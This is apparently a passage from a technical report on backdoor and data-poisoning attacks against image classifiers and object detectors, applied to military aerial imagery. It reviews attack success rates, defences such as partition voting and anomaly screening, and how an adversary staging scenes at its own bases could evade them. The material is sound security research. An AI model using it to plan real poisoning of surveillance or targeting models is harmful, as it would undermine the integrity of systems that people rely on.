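Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, needed a much lower rate to poison object detectors. They used COCO, a public collection with 118,287 training photographs, and chose a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. A search of the existing labels found 1,779 photographs with that arrangement, or 1.5% of the set. The team staged no photographs and changed only the labels, either calling the person a stop sign or deleting the person's box.

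The test footage showed people with umbrellas indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 1 to 17 metres. The attack's average success rate was between 95% and nearly 100% on two versions of the YOLO detector. In a separate test on one video and one detector, the success rate stopped rising once the poisoning rate passed about 0.9%, or roughly 1,065 photographs.

The poisoning rate is about 17 to 28 times lower than in the Chicago face tests, but the number of poisoned pictures is 7 to 14 times higher. So the 15–25% figure partly reflects a small dataset, and a detector trained on a large dataset may still need a thousand poisoned examples. The two experiments differ in task, network and trigger, so they can't show how the required count changes with dataset size. The trigger was not limited to particular objects, since the people and umbrellas on film were new to the detector,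 whereas the Chicago team tested its backdoors on the same ten volunteers.

An arrangement of two objects works well as a trigger at an airfield, because lighting doesn't change whether a trailer is under the left wing. But the objects have to be close together. The part of the detector that handles the finest detail did not respond to the umbrella trigger, probably because each of its cells covers too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella.

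A trigger seems to work less well when it is a kind of object rather than one specific object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public photo collections for objects that often appear beside others, such as jeans, wheels and chairs. They gave a false label to existing photographs that contained the chosen object. At a poisoning rate of 20%, probably about 500 pictures or more, the backdoor worked 68% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. The jeans differed from picture to picture, whereas the Chicago volunteers all wore the same bandana. An opponent would probably do better to use the same model of trailer at every airfield than to rely on trailers in general.

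Attacks with clothing have given mixed results. In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), the detector missed a person wearing a T-shirt from a market in nearly every frame of most test videos. Qian and colleagues list the poisoning rate as 3%, and Zhao and colleagues report that the training set included many real photographs. *Dangerous Cloak* also claims that data poisoning alone cannot plant the backdoor in YOLO detectors, so the attackers altered the training procedure too. That claim looks too general, since Zhao and colleagues planted such a backdoor with false labels alone.

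Qian and colleagues poisoned the training data only with edited pictures, pasting a face onto people in COCO and deleting those people's boxes. On edited test pictures, the attack succeeded 58% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, 85% at 5% and 90% at 50%. These rates appear to be shares of labelled boxes, not pictures. When the trigger was a real T-shirt on film, a detector with an ordinary backdoor missed the wearer in only 3% to 22% of frames, and an unpoisoned detector missed the wearer in up to 5%. Training on deliberately damaged copies of the trigger raised the miss rate to between 36% and 78%, but an attacker must control the training run to do this.

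However, when the Chicago team pasted sunglasses and bandanas into training pictures, the real objects set off the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones did. But a close-up of a face is a much easier setting than a moving, folding T-shirt several metres away.

### When the analyst writes the correct label

All the attacks so far in this section falsify labels or leave them out. The most relevant test for an opponent who can only stage scenes is a comparison case in Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without objects such as sunglasses. In the comparison case, which they call the naive attack, the training set includes real pictures of one person wearing the sunglasses, correctly labeled with that person's name. The attacker hopes the model will link the sunglasses to the name, so that somebody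 else can put them on and pass for that person.

When 5% or 10% of the target person's pictures included sunglasses, the attack never worked for four of five pairs of people. For the fifth pair, success averaged 35% at 5% and 82% at 10%. For that pair, 10% was 23 photographs, under 1% of the whole training set.

The successful pair was unusual. The target wore black-rimmed glasses in most of his ordinary pictures, and before the team added any poison, the model mistook the other person in sunglasses for him 26% of the time. The sunglasses hid features that the model needed to recognise the wearer. The results also depended heavily on the network. At a class share of 10%, the attack on the same pair succeeded 82% of the time on ResNet50, 64% on VGG16 and 5% on Inception-ResNet. A different pair reached 99% on VGG16.

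There is a likely reason why correct labels are so much weaker. With cross-entropy, the usual penalty, the push that a picture gives the model is roughly proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already assigns to the picture's label. Suppose a half-trained model is 99% sure that a picture shows a tanker, with or without a trailer. Under the correct label the push is proportional to 0.01, because the wings and fuselage already explain the answer. If somebody had labelled the picture as a bomber, and the model gave that answer a probability of 1%, the push would be proportional to 0.99, about a hundred times as strong. The real difference is probably smaller, because the model is unsure of everything early in training and may pick up the trailer then.

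Staged scenes should therefore work best where the aircraft is hard to identify, for example with two variants that differ only in a small antenna. Low resolution would also make the aircraft harder to identify, but it would make the trailer harder to detect too. A convincing dummy may not avoid the problem, because if it looks like a tanker to the analyst, it probably looks like one to the model, and training again does little to link the trailer to that label.

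Dao and colleagues also tested stronger clean-label attacks, which edit the pixels of the training pictures. The best one, gradient matching, edits a correctly labelled picture so that training on it moves the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a mislabelled trigger picture would. At a class share of 10%, with the larger of two permitted pixel changes, it worked 98% to 100% of the time on faces but 10% to 36% of the time on animals with a tennis ball. An adversary cannot make these edits by staging scenes alone, and in these tests the attacker also knew which type of network the developers used.

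| Experiment | Training pictures | Labels | Poison count | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, faces | Photographed | False | 76–143 | 15–25% of set | 98% or more for six objects on VGG16 |
| Same study, household objects | Photographed | False | About 45–120 | 5–10% of set | About 90% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Existing photographs | False | About 500 or more | 20% of set | 68% |
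| Zhao and colleagues | Existing photographs | False or deleted | 1,779 | 1.5% of set | 95% to nearly 100% on film |
| Qian and colleagues | Edited | Deleted | Not comparable | 10% of boxes | 86% on edited pictures |
| Dao and colleagues, naive attack on ResNet50 | Photographed | Correct | About 20–40 | 10% of class | 0% for four pairs, 82% for one |
| Same study, gradient matching on faces | Edited | Correct | About 20–40 | 10% of class | 98–100% |

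The zeros in the naive attack don't rule out staging, because Dao and colleagues tested class shares only up to 10%, and an opponent might put the trailer in half or all of the pictures of its own tankers. Patel and colleagues' billboards caused many errors despite correct labels, but that attacker accepted any mistake, and a traffic light may be a weak enough signal for a billboard to compete with. These two results leave the required class share largely unknown. An opponent limited to staging probably needs to control a large part of one class, with a few dozen pictures enough only in lucky cases.

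### Whether forty pictures of one trailer count as forty

No experiment here measures this directly. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned pictures constant and vary how many separate objects and places they show.

In the Chicago team's face tests, repetition did not obviously weaken the backdoor. All the poisoned pictures in a training set showed the same kind of object on the same ten people, so 143 photographs came to about 14 per person. The backdoor then worked on other photographs of those people, and in 95% of the frames of a video of the bandana that the team filmed in a new place. But the training photographs had varied backgrounds and lighting, so they differed from each other much more than forty consecutive frames of drone video would.

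Some pictures also contribute far more to an attack's success than others. Dao and colleagues took the naive attack with 23 poisoned photographs and removed the 34 pictures of the target person that most resembled the trigger pictures in the network's internal representation. The success rate fell from 62% to 6%, whereas it was 70% when they removed 34 at random. In a gradient-matching test, a filter removed 27 of the 37 poisoned pictures (73%), but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time, so the remaining ten were evidently enough. The advantage Yang and colleagues got from choosing varied pictures fits the same pattern.

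Survey statistics has a formula for this kind of repetition. If n pictures of one scene have an average correlation ρ with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, forty video frames are worth 1.1 pictures. At 0.3, which might describe forty satellite images from different seasons, they are worth about 3, and 400 images would hardly add to that. The formula is for estimating averages and nobody has fitted it to poisoning, so the values of ρ are only illustrations. Still, it suggests that a new airfield adds more than another month at the old one.

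Repetition is less of a drawback if the opponent wants an error at one particular place. Carlini and Terzis produced an error on one picture by using copies of that picture. Forty views of one hangar might teach a model something false about that hangar even if they teach it nothing about trailers elsewhere.

The same caution applies to success rates measured on video. Zhao and colleagues tested 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames per second that is less than five minutes of video, and it shows only a few people and umbrellas.

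### Defences designed for pixel patterns

The Chicago team tested four defences against its six working objects, and all performed poorly. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for a small pattern that makes it assign every picture to one class. It flagged 60% of the models with a dot-sticker backdoor, 10% of those with sunglasses and none with the bandana. STRIP blends each incoming picture with others and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually constant. It caught between 11% and 41% of the pictures with a trigger.

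Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the training set for pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. They found roughly 40% to 55% of the poison. Activation Clustering also had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, and retraining without the pictures Spectral Signatures flagged reduced the attack's success by less than 2%. According to the team, a real bandana activates many of the same parts of the network as ordinary pictures do, so the poisoned photographs don't stand out.

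Wenger and colleagues repeated the four tests on their relabelled photographs. Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poison this time, but removing it lowered the attack's success rate by only 4% on average. The other three tests found between 4% and 16% of the poison.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures may have failed partly because most of the pictures in the target class were poisoned. Both methods look for an unusual minority within a class, but at the 25% poisoning rate in the Chicago tests, about three quarters of the target's pictures were poisoned. In Dao and colleagues' gradient-matching test, where only 10% of the class was poisoned, Spectral Signatures found 36 of the 37 poisoned pictures and the attack stopped working, though that test also differed in using poisoned pictures with edited pixels. An opponent who supplies most of the pictures of one aircraft type might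 therefore escape both methods.

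## How much poisoning a defended model can tolerate

Most of the defences that failed against physical triggers tried to find the poisoned pictures or the backdoor. A defender can also leave the poison in the training set and train the model so that a small amount of it doesn't change the model's answers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate.

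### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Suppose the best training method needs n clean examples to answer accurately. According to the conjecture, no defence can then tolerate more than Θ(N/n) poisoned examples in a training set of N, which means about N/n, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on N or n.

For N = 100,000 and n = 1,000, N/n is 100. The conjecture doesn't give the constant factor, so the real limit could be 20 or 500. It does predict that ten times as much clean data would allow ten times as much poison.

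If an opponent has poisoned 10 of the 100,000 examples, about 90% of random draws of 1,000 contain no poison, and a defender could compare the answers learned from many such draws. With 100 poisoned examples, only 37% of draws are clean. With 500, fewer than 1% are, and the defender can no longer find enough clean examples to learn the task.

The limit applies to one test picture at a time, because some pictures are easier to learn than others. In this limit, n counts draws from the whole archive, so it is large for a rare aircraft. Suppose a model needs 10 pictures of a type that supplies 400 of the archive's 100,000. It has to draw about 2,500 pictures to get those 10, so N/n is about 40. Adding 100,000 pictures of other types doubles both N and n, and the limit stays at about 40. For a single aircraft type, the size of the archive matters much less than the number of pictures of that type.

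Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three idealised problems. In the easiest, the learner can already sort pictures perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's name. It needs a number of examples proportional to k, and an attacker who changes about 1/k of the set can defeat any learner. For example, suppose a set of N pictures includes two aircraft types with N/k pictures each. If the attacker swaps the labels on half the pictures of each type, N/k labels change and each type carries both names equally often, so no learner can tell which name is right.

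In the hardest problem, the labels of m possible inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples, and an attacker who poisons about 1/m of the training set can succeed. In the third problem, the examples of each class form a round cluster. With k classes, the learner needs about k/Δ examples and the attacker needs to poison about Δ/k of the training set, where Δ is larger when the test point is clearly closer to one cluster than to the next.

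A more general argument connects the two quantities. Let δ measure how much two possible versions of the world differ in the data they produce. A learner that has to tell them apart needs at least

τ/δ

examples, where τ is the reliability it wants, and an attacker can make one version look like the other by changing about

δ × N

examples. A small difference therefore makes learning slow and poisoning cheap. Two variants of a bomber that differ by one antenna would be an example.

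The attacker in the conjecture can both insert and remove examples. An opponent can do roughly the same by putting a dummy on an apron or keeping a real bomber in its hangar. But the conjecture's attacker also knows what the clean data look like overall and can choose any picture with any label. An opponent who only stages scenes is weaker and would presumably need more pictures. The conjecture limits how much poisoning a defender can hope to tolerate, but it doesn't show that 100 staged pictures would be enough to break a model.

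### Why attacks with a near-constant count don't contradict it

Under the conjecture, tolerance grows with the amount of clean data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents worked on small and large training sets. Both can be true because the conjecture is about the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, which makes no special use of the extra clean data to resist a backdoor. With n = 1,000, expanding the archive from 100,000 to 10 million examples would raise the limit from the order of 100 to the order of 10,000, but an undefended model might still fail at a few hundred. So a large archive may protect its owner only if the developers choose a training method that exploits its size.

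### When one example is enough

One poisoned training example can be enough to backdoor some undefended models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear models and certain neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their attacker never sees the training data but must know its size, the type of model, the training method and its settings, and the range of the model's outputs. The attacker also needs an upper bound R on the length of any honest input. An input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares.

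The attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs, places one example far out in that direction and gives it the target label. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every honest picture, so the honest pictures do little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned one. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the same pattern to a new input. For a linear classifier trained on s examples, the poisoned example has to be longer than

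½ × (sτR + √(s²τ²R² + 4/C))

where τ limits how closely any honest example lines up with the chosen direction, and C is the weight that training gives to errors.

For a large training set this is roughly sτR, so the required length grows with the amount of clean data. The attacker can succeed with a single example by making it stronger. For 50,000 32-by-32-pixel colour thumbnails, a rough calculation puts the required length above 4,000 times R, which no photograph could have.

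Much weaker examples worked in experiments. On CIFAR-10, with the task reduced to telling vehicles from animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest honest picture, and the backdoor worked on every test picture. But the pattern added at test time was about four times as long as the longest honest picture, which is probably more than a real camera could record.

The proof for neural networks also requires very wide layers with no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. After training, the network's weights must still be close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. Standard image-recognition networks don't obviously meet these conditions. Peinemann and colleagues also didn't analyze detection, and a routine check for inputs of extreme size might remove an example as large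 as the proof requires.

The attack is easier when the honest data never vary in some direction, for example because one pixel is always black. The length the attacker needs then no longer depends on the size of the training set, and a linear model's outputs on honest data don't change at all. A staged scene might gain some of this advantage by including an object that appears nowhere else in the archive. The comparison is loose, though, because an object such as a trailer shares its colours and edges with thousands of other things.

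### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) described a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The developers split the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every new picture. Each training picture's part depends only on its own content. Levine and Feizi added up its pixel values and took the remainder after division by k. Adding or removing one picture therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

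Suppose there are 250 models, and 160 of them call an aircraft a tanker, 60 call it a transport and 30 give other answers. Each model that switches from tanker to transport cuts the lead of 100 by two, so 50 switches produce a tie at 110 votes each. In general the answer is safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

changes, rounded down. If the runner-up wins ties, the defender has to subtract one vote from the lead first. Here the result is 50 or 49.

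The guarantee counts changes to the training set, and an altered picture counts as two, because the original leaves one part of the set and the altered version usually lands in another. Staging often alters a picture rather than adding one, because the satellite would have photographed the apron anyway, and the archive now holds a picture with a dummy on it instead of an unstaged one. The guarantee in the example would then cover only about 25 staged pictures.

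A vote among k models cannot guarantee protection against more than k/2 changes to the training data. More protection therefore requires splitting the data into more parts, which leaves each model fewer pictures to learn from. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column shows the number of changes at which half of the test pictures were still guaranteed to get the right answer.

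| Training set | Pictures | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, thumbnails | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, thumbnails | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

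Nine changes on CIFAR-10 is fewer than the 20 altered pictures Yang and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. The defended model was also less accurate, at 70% compared with about 94% for Yang and colleagues' ordinary network. On the traffic signs, both accuracy and tolerance collapsed when the data was split into 100 parts, because each model had only about 390 pictures, or nine per type of sign.

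If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, this kind of vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each part is just large enough to learn from. With N = 100,000 and n = 1,000, there would be about 100 parts, and the vote would be guaranteed to withstand at most 50 changes. The conjecture also implies that a training method that learns from fewer pictures strengthens the defence. When Wang and colleagues tested this by altering only the data augmentation, the number of changes the vote could tolerate at a similar accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

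A second version of the defence, which protects only against false labels, does much better. On CIFAR-10 it tolerated 392 false labels at 89% accuracy. But every model in it also learns from all the pictures with the labels removed. This assumes the pictures are trustworthy, which they aren't if an opponent stages scenes.

### What voting costs on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the vote on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the training data was split into three parts, and to 18.3% with 16 parts. When the right answer only had to be among 100 guesses, accuracy with 16 parts fell much less, from 97% to 83%. A model that separates aircraft from vehicles would probably lose less accuracy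 than one that has to name the variant of an aircraft.

Computing time was less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts, so training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. Running the 16 models took longer, at 119 seconds rather than 15 for 50,000 pictures.

They also attacked the models with a simple backdoor and false labels. A vote among sixteen models can guarantee safety against at most eight changes, but it often withstood far more. When the trigger was a single black pixel, an attack with 1,281 poisoned pictures succeeded 67% of the time against one model and 0.35% of the time against the vote. When the trigger was a black square of 16 by 16 pixels, the vote cut the success rate from 70% to 23% with 32 poisoned pictures and from 95% to 84% with 128, but made almost no difference with 384.

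Splitting the data helps here because it also splits the poison. Each part has about the same poisoning rate as the whole set but only a sixteenth as many poisoned pictures, and a model doesn't learn the trigger below a certain number. That number is evidently very low for the black square. With 128 poisoned pictures in the whole set, each of the 16 models had about eight among its 80,000 pictures.

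### One staged scene in many parts

The guarantee treats each picture as a separate change. A staged scene can appear in hundreds of pictures, and two frames of the same apron differ slightly in their pixel values, so they would usually land in different parts. If P frames scatter at random over k parts, they reach on average

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^P)

of them. With 250 parts, 50 frames reach about 45 parts and 400 frames about 200. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 400 in just over 13 seconds, so one short drone video of one dummy could void the guarantee for almost every answer.

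The practical damage might be small, because each model would have only one or two of the frames, and the ImageNet results suggest that this is often too few to teach it a subtle trigger. But the defence was supposed to provide a guarantee, and these experiments show only a tendency.

Splitting the pictures by site would restore it. If the developers put all pictures of an airfield in the same part, a staged scene there can change only one vote, however many pictures it produces. An altered picture also stays in the same part, so it affects one vote instead of two. To overturn the 160 to 60 vote, the opponent would have to stage scenes at about 50 airfields, each in a different part.

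The closest tests of this idea come from federated learning, in which many contributors train a shared model without handing over their data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) included a method that splits the contributors into separate groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds up to a certain number of malicious contributors, however they attack. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) used random groups instead, and guaranteed the right answer on 88% of MNIST's test digits with 20 malicious contributors among 1,000. With reconnaissance pictures, an airfield would take the place of a contributor, but nobody seems to have tried this.

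Rare aircraft are the main difficulty. Even under a random split, 400 tanker pictures spread over 250 parts give each model fewer than two on average. If the tankers use only six airfields, a split by site gives tanker pictures to at most six of the 250 models. The other 244 can't recognise a tanker, so the right answer loses the vote even without poisoning. The developers would need far fewer parts, which would shrink the guarantee.

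The method also assumes that the opponent hasn't manipulated most sites. But the opponent owns every base where its tankers are kept, and could put an identical yellow trailer at each one. Every model that learns about tankers would then learn about the trailer too, and their votes would agree. Pictures of the tankers at foreign airfields, or of the same type of aircraft in another country's service, would help the defender more than a better way of splitting the data.

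Splitting the data by date has similar strengths and weaknesses. Wang and Feizi (*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, 2023) proposed training a new model in each period on recent data only and letting the latest models vote. They tested this on news headlines sorted by month. If a military trained one model a month, each on the latest two months of pictures, three months of staging could change at most four votes, however many pictures were poisoned. But an opponent who parked the trailers beside its tankers for years would eventually influence every model in the vote.

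### Screening the pictures before training

Screening is meant to remove the poison before training starts. Liezenga and colleagues reviewed methods for object detectors and found that most of them search for an added patch. Some look for areas with unusually irregular pixels. Others use a second model trained to outline patches, or look for an area whose content or texture doesn't fit the rest of the picture. TRACE instead checks whether a trained detector's output stays suspiciously steady when the background changes.

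In September 2025, Liezenga and colleagues compared several methods with military use in mind. They built a dataset of 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, mostly taken from the ground, and added two standard photo collections. Their own method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but odd patches badly. AutoDetect measures the error in every square of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the picture if the worst square is extreme compared with a clean reference set. For the military pictures, 99 reference images were enough, few enough to check by hand.

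The team scored each method by the chance that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military pictures and 0.97 on both standard collections. PAD, an existing patch finder, scored 0.90 on the military pictures but only 0.63 on COCO. Four methods from industrial inspection did poorly. Three of them did about as well as guessing on COCO, probably because they rely on normal pictures looking nearly the same.

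These scores are for digital patches of 25 by 25 pixels in pictures of 320 by 320. AutoDetect's score on COCO fell to 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for those 10 pixels wide. A trailer that covers 20 by 8 pixels would fill about a quarter of one of AutoDetect's squares. It is also an ordinary object, which an autoencoder can presumably rebuild easily. Liezenga and colleagues did not test physical patches, and they expect AutoDetect to do badly against poison that isn't a patch. A staged scene contains nothing that such a method could flag as an anomaly.

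### How the poisoning rate changes the picture

The same study measured how the attack's success depended on the poisoning rate. The attacker added a patch and relabelled every object in the poisoned pictures as a military truck. With 20% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack on the YOLOv10 detector succeeded at most 10% of the time. At 30% it succeeded between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on patch size, and at 40% between 37% and 50%.

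On clean pictures, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, fell from 95% without poison to 80–86% at a poisoning rate of 30% and 65–77% at 40%. The detector also mistook other objects for trucks about as often without the patch as with it, so the false labels probably caused many of these errors. Developers who test on correctly labelled pictures would notice such a large drop in F1, so an attack that needs this much poison is easy to catch. An attack that works with a few dozen pictures is a harder problem for defenders.

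Low poisoning rates also make screening less efficient. Liezenga and colleagues tested detection only on sets in which half the pictures were poisoned, and AutoDetect classified 95% of one such set correctly. Suppose a screening method catches 95% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the archive holds 100,000 pictures. If half the archive is poisoned, 95% of the 50,000 flagged pictures are poisoned. If only 1% is poisoned, the method flags 5,900 pictures, of which 950, or about 16%, are poisoned.

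| Poisoned pictures in the archive | Poisoned pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Share of flagged pictures that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 40 (0.04%) | 38 | 4,998 | 0.8% |

With 40 poisoned pictures, the defender would have to throw away about 5,000 clean ones or pay analysts to check more than 130 flagged pictures for each poisoned one. A method that flags unusual pictures may first remove those of rare aircraft and unusual weather, which are the most important to keep. No experiment described here measured how many clean pictures a military would lose at a realistic poisoning rate.

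From the opponent's side, a screen raises the number of pictures to stage. If an attack needs P poisoned pictures in the training set and the screen catches a share d of them, the opponent has to supply about

P / (1 − d)

If a screen catches half the poisoned pictures, the adversary must supply twice as many to get the same number through; if it catches 95%, the adversary must supply 20 times as many. The formula assumes that the screen catches each picture independently, but forty pictures of one trailer would more likely all pass or all fail.

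To screen for staged scenes, a developer would have to examine the archive as a whole. Once analysts had labelled the objects, the developer could count how often each one appears beside each aircraft type. The counts would reveal a trailer that stands only beside tankers, but also fuel trucks, hoses and the ordinary equipment of a tanker base. The developer would then have to decide which of these associations the opponent had arranged.

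## What share of the imagery an adversary can realistically control

An opponent may control nearly every image of its own equipment while controlling only a tiny part of all the imagery a military collects. Most of that imagery shows farmland, cities, neutral ports and the military's own bases, where an opponent can arrange very little. The opponent's equipment, however, is usually on sites it runs. A tanker aircraft, for example, spends most of its life on its owner's airfields.

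### Presence, appearance, surroundings and frequency

An opponent has the most control over whether an object is in the open. It can tow a bomber into a hangar or set up a dummy beside the runway. Hiding real aircraft also increases the share of pictures that are staged. If an archive would otherwise hold 400 genuine pictures of an aircraft type, adding 40 staged ones makes them 9% of the total. If the opponent also keeps aircraft indoors often enough to prevent 300 of the genuine pictures, the same 40 make up 29%.

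The opponent can also change how an object looks with paint, covers or added parts, but the labeller must still assign it to the class the opponent wants to poison. *FAIR1M* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a large set of satellite pictures in which labellers put hard-to-recognise objects into an "other" category. A heavily disguised bomber might end up there too, and would then poison that category instead of the intended one.

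An aircraft's surroundings are usually the easiest to change, since parking a trailer doesn't affect the aircraft. The change matters only if it is still visible after the image is cropped. *Muti-type Aircraft of Remote Sensing Images* (MTARSI, 2019) is a public dataset in which every picture contains exactly one complete aircraft. Sun and colleagues give the picture size as 256 by 256 pixels, which at a resolution of 0.3 metres is a square 77 metres wide. A trailer under the wing would normally fit in the picture, but two bombers side by side would not.

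The adversary has the least control over how often the enemy sees a scene. It can leave the trailer out for a year or repeat the arrangement at more bases, but the enemy decides where to point its sensors, and satellites pass overhead only at certain times.

### What the open datasets contain

Public datasets of military objects give some idea of how concentrated the examples are. The largest of the three below is mostly civilian.

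| Dataset | Images | Labelled objects | Types | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR20, military aircraft | 3,842 | 22,341 | 20 | 60 military airports |
| HRSC2016, ships | 1,061 | 2,976 | More than 25 | 6 harbours |
| FAIR1M, mixed objects | 15,266 | 1.02 million | 37 | More than 100 airports, harbours and cities |

*MAR20* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses aircraft pictures from Google Earth. Each picture shows about six aircraft on average, and the average type has 1,117 examples. Fourteen of the types are American and six are Russian, according to the class list in *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026). The types include some of the rarest large aircraft in service.

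One of the aircraft types in MAR20 is the Tu-160, a Russian heavy bomber. *Strategic aviation*, a reference page on Russia's nuclear forces, estimated that 11 were operational in early 2020. If the Tu-160 had the average number of examples in MAR20, each airframe would appear about 100 times, so changing the appearance of six aircraft would alter roughly half the Tu-160 examples. In peacetime, Russia operated them all from one base, Engels, near Saratov, so changes at that airfield could affect almost every picture of the aircraft.

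The American bombers and large transports are nearly as concentrated. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) lists the main B-52 units at Barksdale and Minot, and a 2020 photograph caption from Barksdale Air Force Base, *U.S. B-52s Cross Atlantic for BTF Mission Supporting NATO*, calls Minot "the only other B-52 base". Air & Space Forces Magazine (2020) listed the 62 B-1Bs at four locations. All 52 C-5 transports belong to four bases, according to the U.S. Air Force's *C-5M Super Galaxy* fact sheet. If Google Earth images show these aircraft mostly at their home bases, no more than four of MAR20's 60 airports supplied most of the examples of each type. For the B-52, a reasonable guess is that two bases supplied 70–95% of the examples, and the rest came from storage yards, repair depots and deployments.

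That guess depends on basing records, because a total of 60 airports says little about any one type. The ship dataset allows a firmer calculation. Liu, Yuan and colleagues, in *A High Resolution Optical Satellite Image Dataset for Ship Recognition*, collected all of HRSC2016's labelled pictures from six harbours. With n sites, the k sites that contribute most to a class must supply at least

k / n

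of its examples. For every ship type in HRSC2016, three harbours therefore supplied at least half the examples, and two supplied at least a third. The true shares are probably higher, because navies tend to keep ships of one type together. Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of datasets, places the original pictures in American harbours. For American warship types, the owner of the ships therefore also controlled, or could have arranged access to, most of the surroundings.

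Even when a dataset draws on more ports, a few of them can still supply much of a class. Sun and colleagues describe a later ship dataset, FGSD, with 5,634 ships in 43 classes. Its images came from 17 large ports in four countries. By the same calculation, the three main ports for any class supplied at least 18% of its examples, but if a class belongs to one of the four navies, most of its examples probably came from that navy's own ports.

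HRSC2016 also shows how a staged pattern could get into the test data. Liu and colleagues downloaded older and current pictures of the same places, then assigned each picture at random to training or testing, without keeping each harbour's pictures in the same set. If somebody had moored a particular barge beside every destroyer in one harbour, the barge would almost certainly have appeared in both sets.

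FAIR1M is closer to a general archive of background imagery, and warships are its only military class. Its ten named aircraft types are all airliners, photographed at 34 airports. Chen (2026) found in *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive* that small cars, vans and dump trucks, three of the 37 categories, account for more than 70% of the labelled objects in the training set. An opponent who staged every warship would control the whole warship class while barely raising the poisoning rate.

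### Finer labels give the opponent more control

The class share depends on how broadly the developers define each label. Russia controls most of a class labeled "Tu-160", but a class labeled "bomber" also includes American and Chinese aircraft, and none of the three countries controls most of it. Suppose a set has 20 aircraft types with 1,117 examples each, and the opponent has staged half the examples of one type. The opponent's class share is 50% if each type has its own label and 2.5% if all the types share the label "military aircraft".

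Developers seem to be moving towards finer labels. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026) describes the older xView dataset, which separates aircraft into groups such as "Small Aircraft" and "Cargo Plane", as too coarse for applications that must identify the aircraft model. Labels for ground vehicles are not yet as fine. The MVRSD dataset has only five vehicle classes, including "Armored Fighting Vehicles" and "Large Military Vehicles". In classes this broad, photographs of other armies' vehicles would dilute the effect of anything one army arranged.

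Very fine labels also cause a problem for the adversary, because a model may never learn to recognise a class with too few examples. In FAIR1M, Sun and colleagues tested five detectors on the C919, a new Chinese airliner that was then very rare. All five scored below 1% on the C919 in average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, compared with 48% to 74% on the Boeing 747. An adversary who controls every picture of a new aircraft therefore gains little while the model can't recognise that aircraft anyway.

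### What brings the class share down

The class share can be written as

class share = u × a × f

where u is the share of a type's examples that come from places under the opponent's control, a is the share of those that date from after the staging began, and f is the share of those later pictures that show the staged pattern. With u at 90%, a at 30% and f at 50%, the class share is 13.5%. An opponent who controls nearly every base may thus poison only about one example in seven.

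The age of the archive can matter more than any other factor, because an adversary can't stage scenes in pictures that have already been taken. If an archive grew evenly over ten years and staging began two years ago, only 20% of the pictures were taken since then, so even perfect staging at every base can't poison more than a fifth of the class. A developer who trains only on recent pictures loses this protection, although doing so helps if the opponent staged scenes only for a limited time in the past.

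Exports mostly reduce u. Only the United States has flown the B-52, B-1B, F-22 and C-5, but more than twenty air forces have bought the F-16. An American staging campaign could not easily include F-16s at Belgian or Egyptian bases. Foreign air forces also fly several of the Russian types in MAR20, including the Su-24 and Su-35.

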